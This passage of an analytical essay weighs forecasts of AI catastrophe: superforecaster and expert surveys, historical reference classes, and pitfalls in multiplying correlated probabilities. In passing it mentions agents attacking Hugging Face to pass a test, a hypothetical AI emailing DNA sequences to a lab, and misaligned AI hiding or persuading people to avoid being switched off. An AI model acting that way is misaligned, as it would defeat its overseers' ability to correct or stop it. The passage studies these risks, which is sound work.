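In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a forecasting tournament for superforecasters and specialists. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI specialist gave 12%. These figures are also unconditional. FRI intended the two groups to debate and revise their views, but one participant later said that hardly any debate took place in their part of the tournament.

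FRI then brought together people worried about AI and sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The two groups disagreed more about the coming decades than about the more distant future. This fits the distinction between a barrier and a delay. A sceptic who thinks AI will need a very long time to gain power may give a low probability for 2100 without believing that anything would stop it in the end.

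The worried group thought they would learn most from evidence about alignment. The sceptics cared more about whether AI systems would develop lethal technologies or show harmful power-seeking. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence of the kind the sceptics had in mind, although the agents were trying to pass a test and harmed nobody physically.

FRI's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel mostly asks about the speed and effects of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on the panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast of AI's importance implies very little about what a misaligned AGI would do.

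### Estimates from historical comparisons

Another approach is to count how often events resembling the arrival of superhuman AI ended badly. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects dozens of these comparisons, known as reference classes. They include new species much more intelligent than existing ones, past inventions that seemed threatening, and governments and corporations.

Depending on how he interprets and combines them, the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control ranges from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. The difference again suggests that AI could gain a great deal of power without everyone dying, but a share of resources isn't a probability of takeover, and AI could also control resources on people's behalf.

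The choice of comparison makes an enormous difference. After humans arrived, up to two-thirds of the large animal species in some places went extinct, whereas no invention has ever wiped out humanity. To avoid concluding that the risk from inventions is zero, Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule. If *n* threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is

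0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

This gives 2.4% with 20 such inventions and 6.3% with seven, so the answer depends on which inventions we count as threatening enough. He acknowledges that the result relies heavily on the starting assumption, because nobody has observed a human extinction.

These estimates cover superhuman AGI in general, including aligned AGI, so they can't show what would happen if it were misaligned. They are more useful as a check on confidence, since most of the comparisons don't support a better-than-even chance of doom. The comparison with species is the most worrying and arguably the closest to the case of a misaligned superintelligence, because other animals had no say in what humans wanted.

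### Whether multiplying steps gives the wrong answer

Soares's complaint about multi-stage estimates is partly right. When the steps share a cause, it is easy to multiply the wrong numbers.

Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, and we think both are equally likely. If it is hard, each of three steps towards doom has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The average chance for every step is 50%, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But the real chance of all three is

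½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

The mistake is to keep using 50% for the next step after assuming that the previous one has happened. If it has, alignment is probably hard, and the chance of the next step rises to 82%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one correctly takes into account that the earlier steps have happened.

Soares's point about avoiding very high probabilities also holds. Someone who never gives a single premise more than 95% can't get above 74% for six premises combined, even if the conclusion is almost certain. Carlsmith tried to check for this by compressing his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, but he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

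Other forecasters' estimates were less consistent. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He may have been counting routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his own total for such routes.

A single vivid story can cause the opposite error. The details in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory make it more convincing, but each detail is another thing that could go wrong. If a plan needs six steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the plan works only 26% of the time. Other plans would raise the AI's overall chance of success, but someone would have to estimate how good they are.

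It therefore helps to estimate the answer both ways and explain any difference. These problems also affect a short chain less than a long one. Once we assume that AGI is misaligned, we no longer need to estimate several of Carlsmith's premises, and we mostly have to judge whether people could stop it.

### What a poor record on AI progress implies

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers estimate when machines will have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio, their answer was 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The answers depend a lot on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the 2024 answer was 2098.

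Underestimating AI progress mainly affects estimates of whether AGI will arrive by a given date. If we raise Carlsmith's feasibility premise from 65% to 100%, his overall estimate rises from about 5% to 8%, but the chance of catastrophe given his premises up to and including the difficulty of alignment stays at 25%. Forecasters who were wrong about how soon AI would solve hard mathematics problems may still be right about whether people could switch off a rogue system.

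But the two kinds of error are partly related. If AI improves faster than expected, people have less time to notice misalignment and correct it. A forecaster who underestimates what AI can do may also underestimate how well it could hide, persuade people or run a factory. The superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment could be too low for this reason, but we can't estimate by how much from their record on AI progress.
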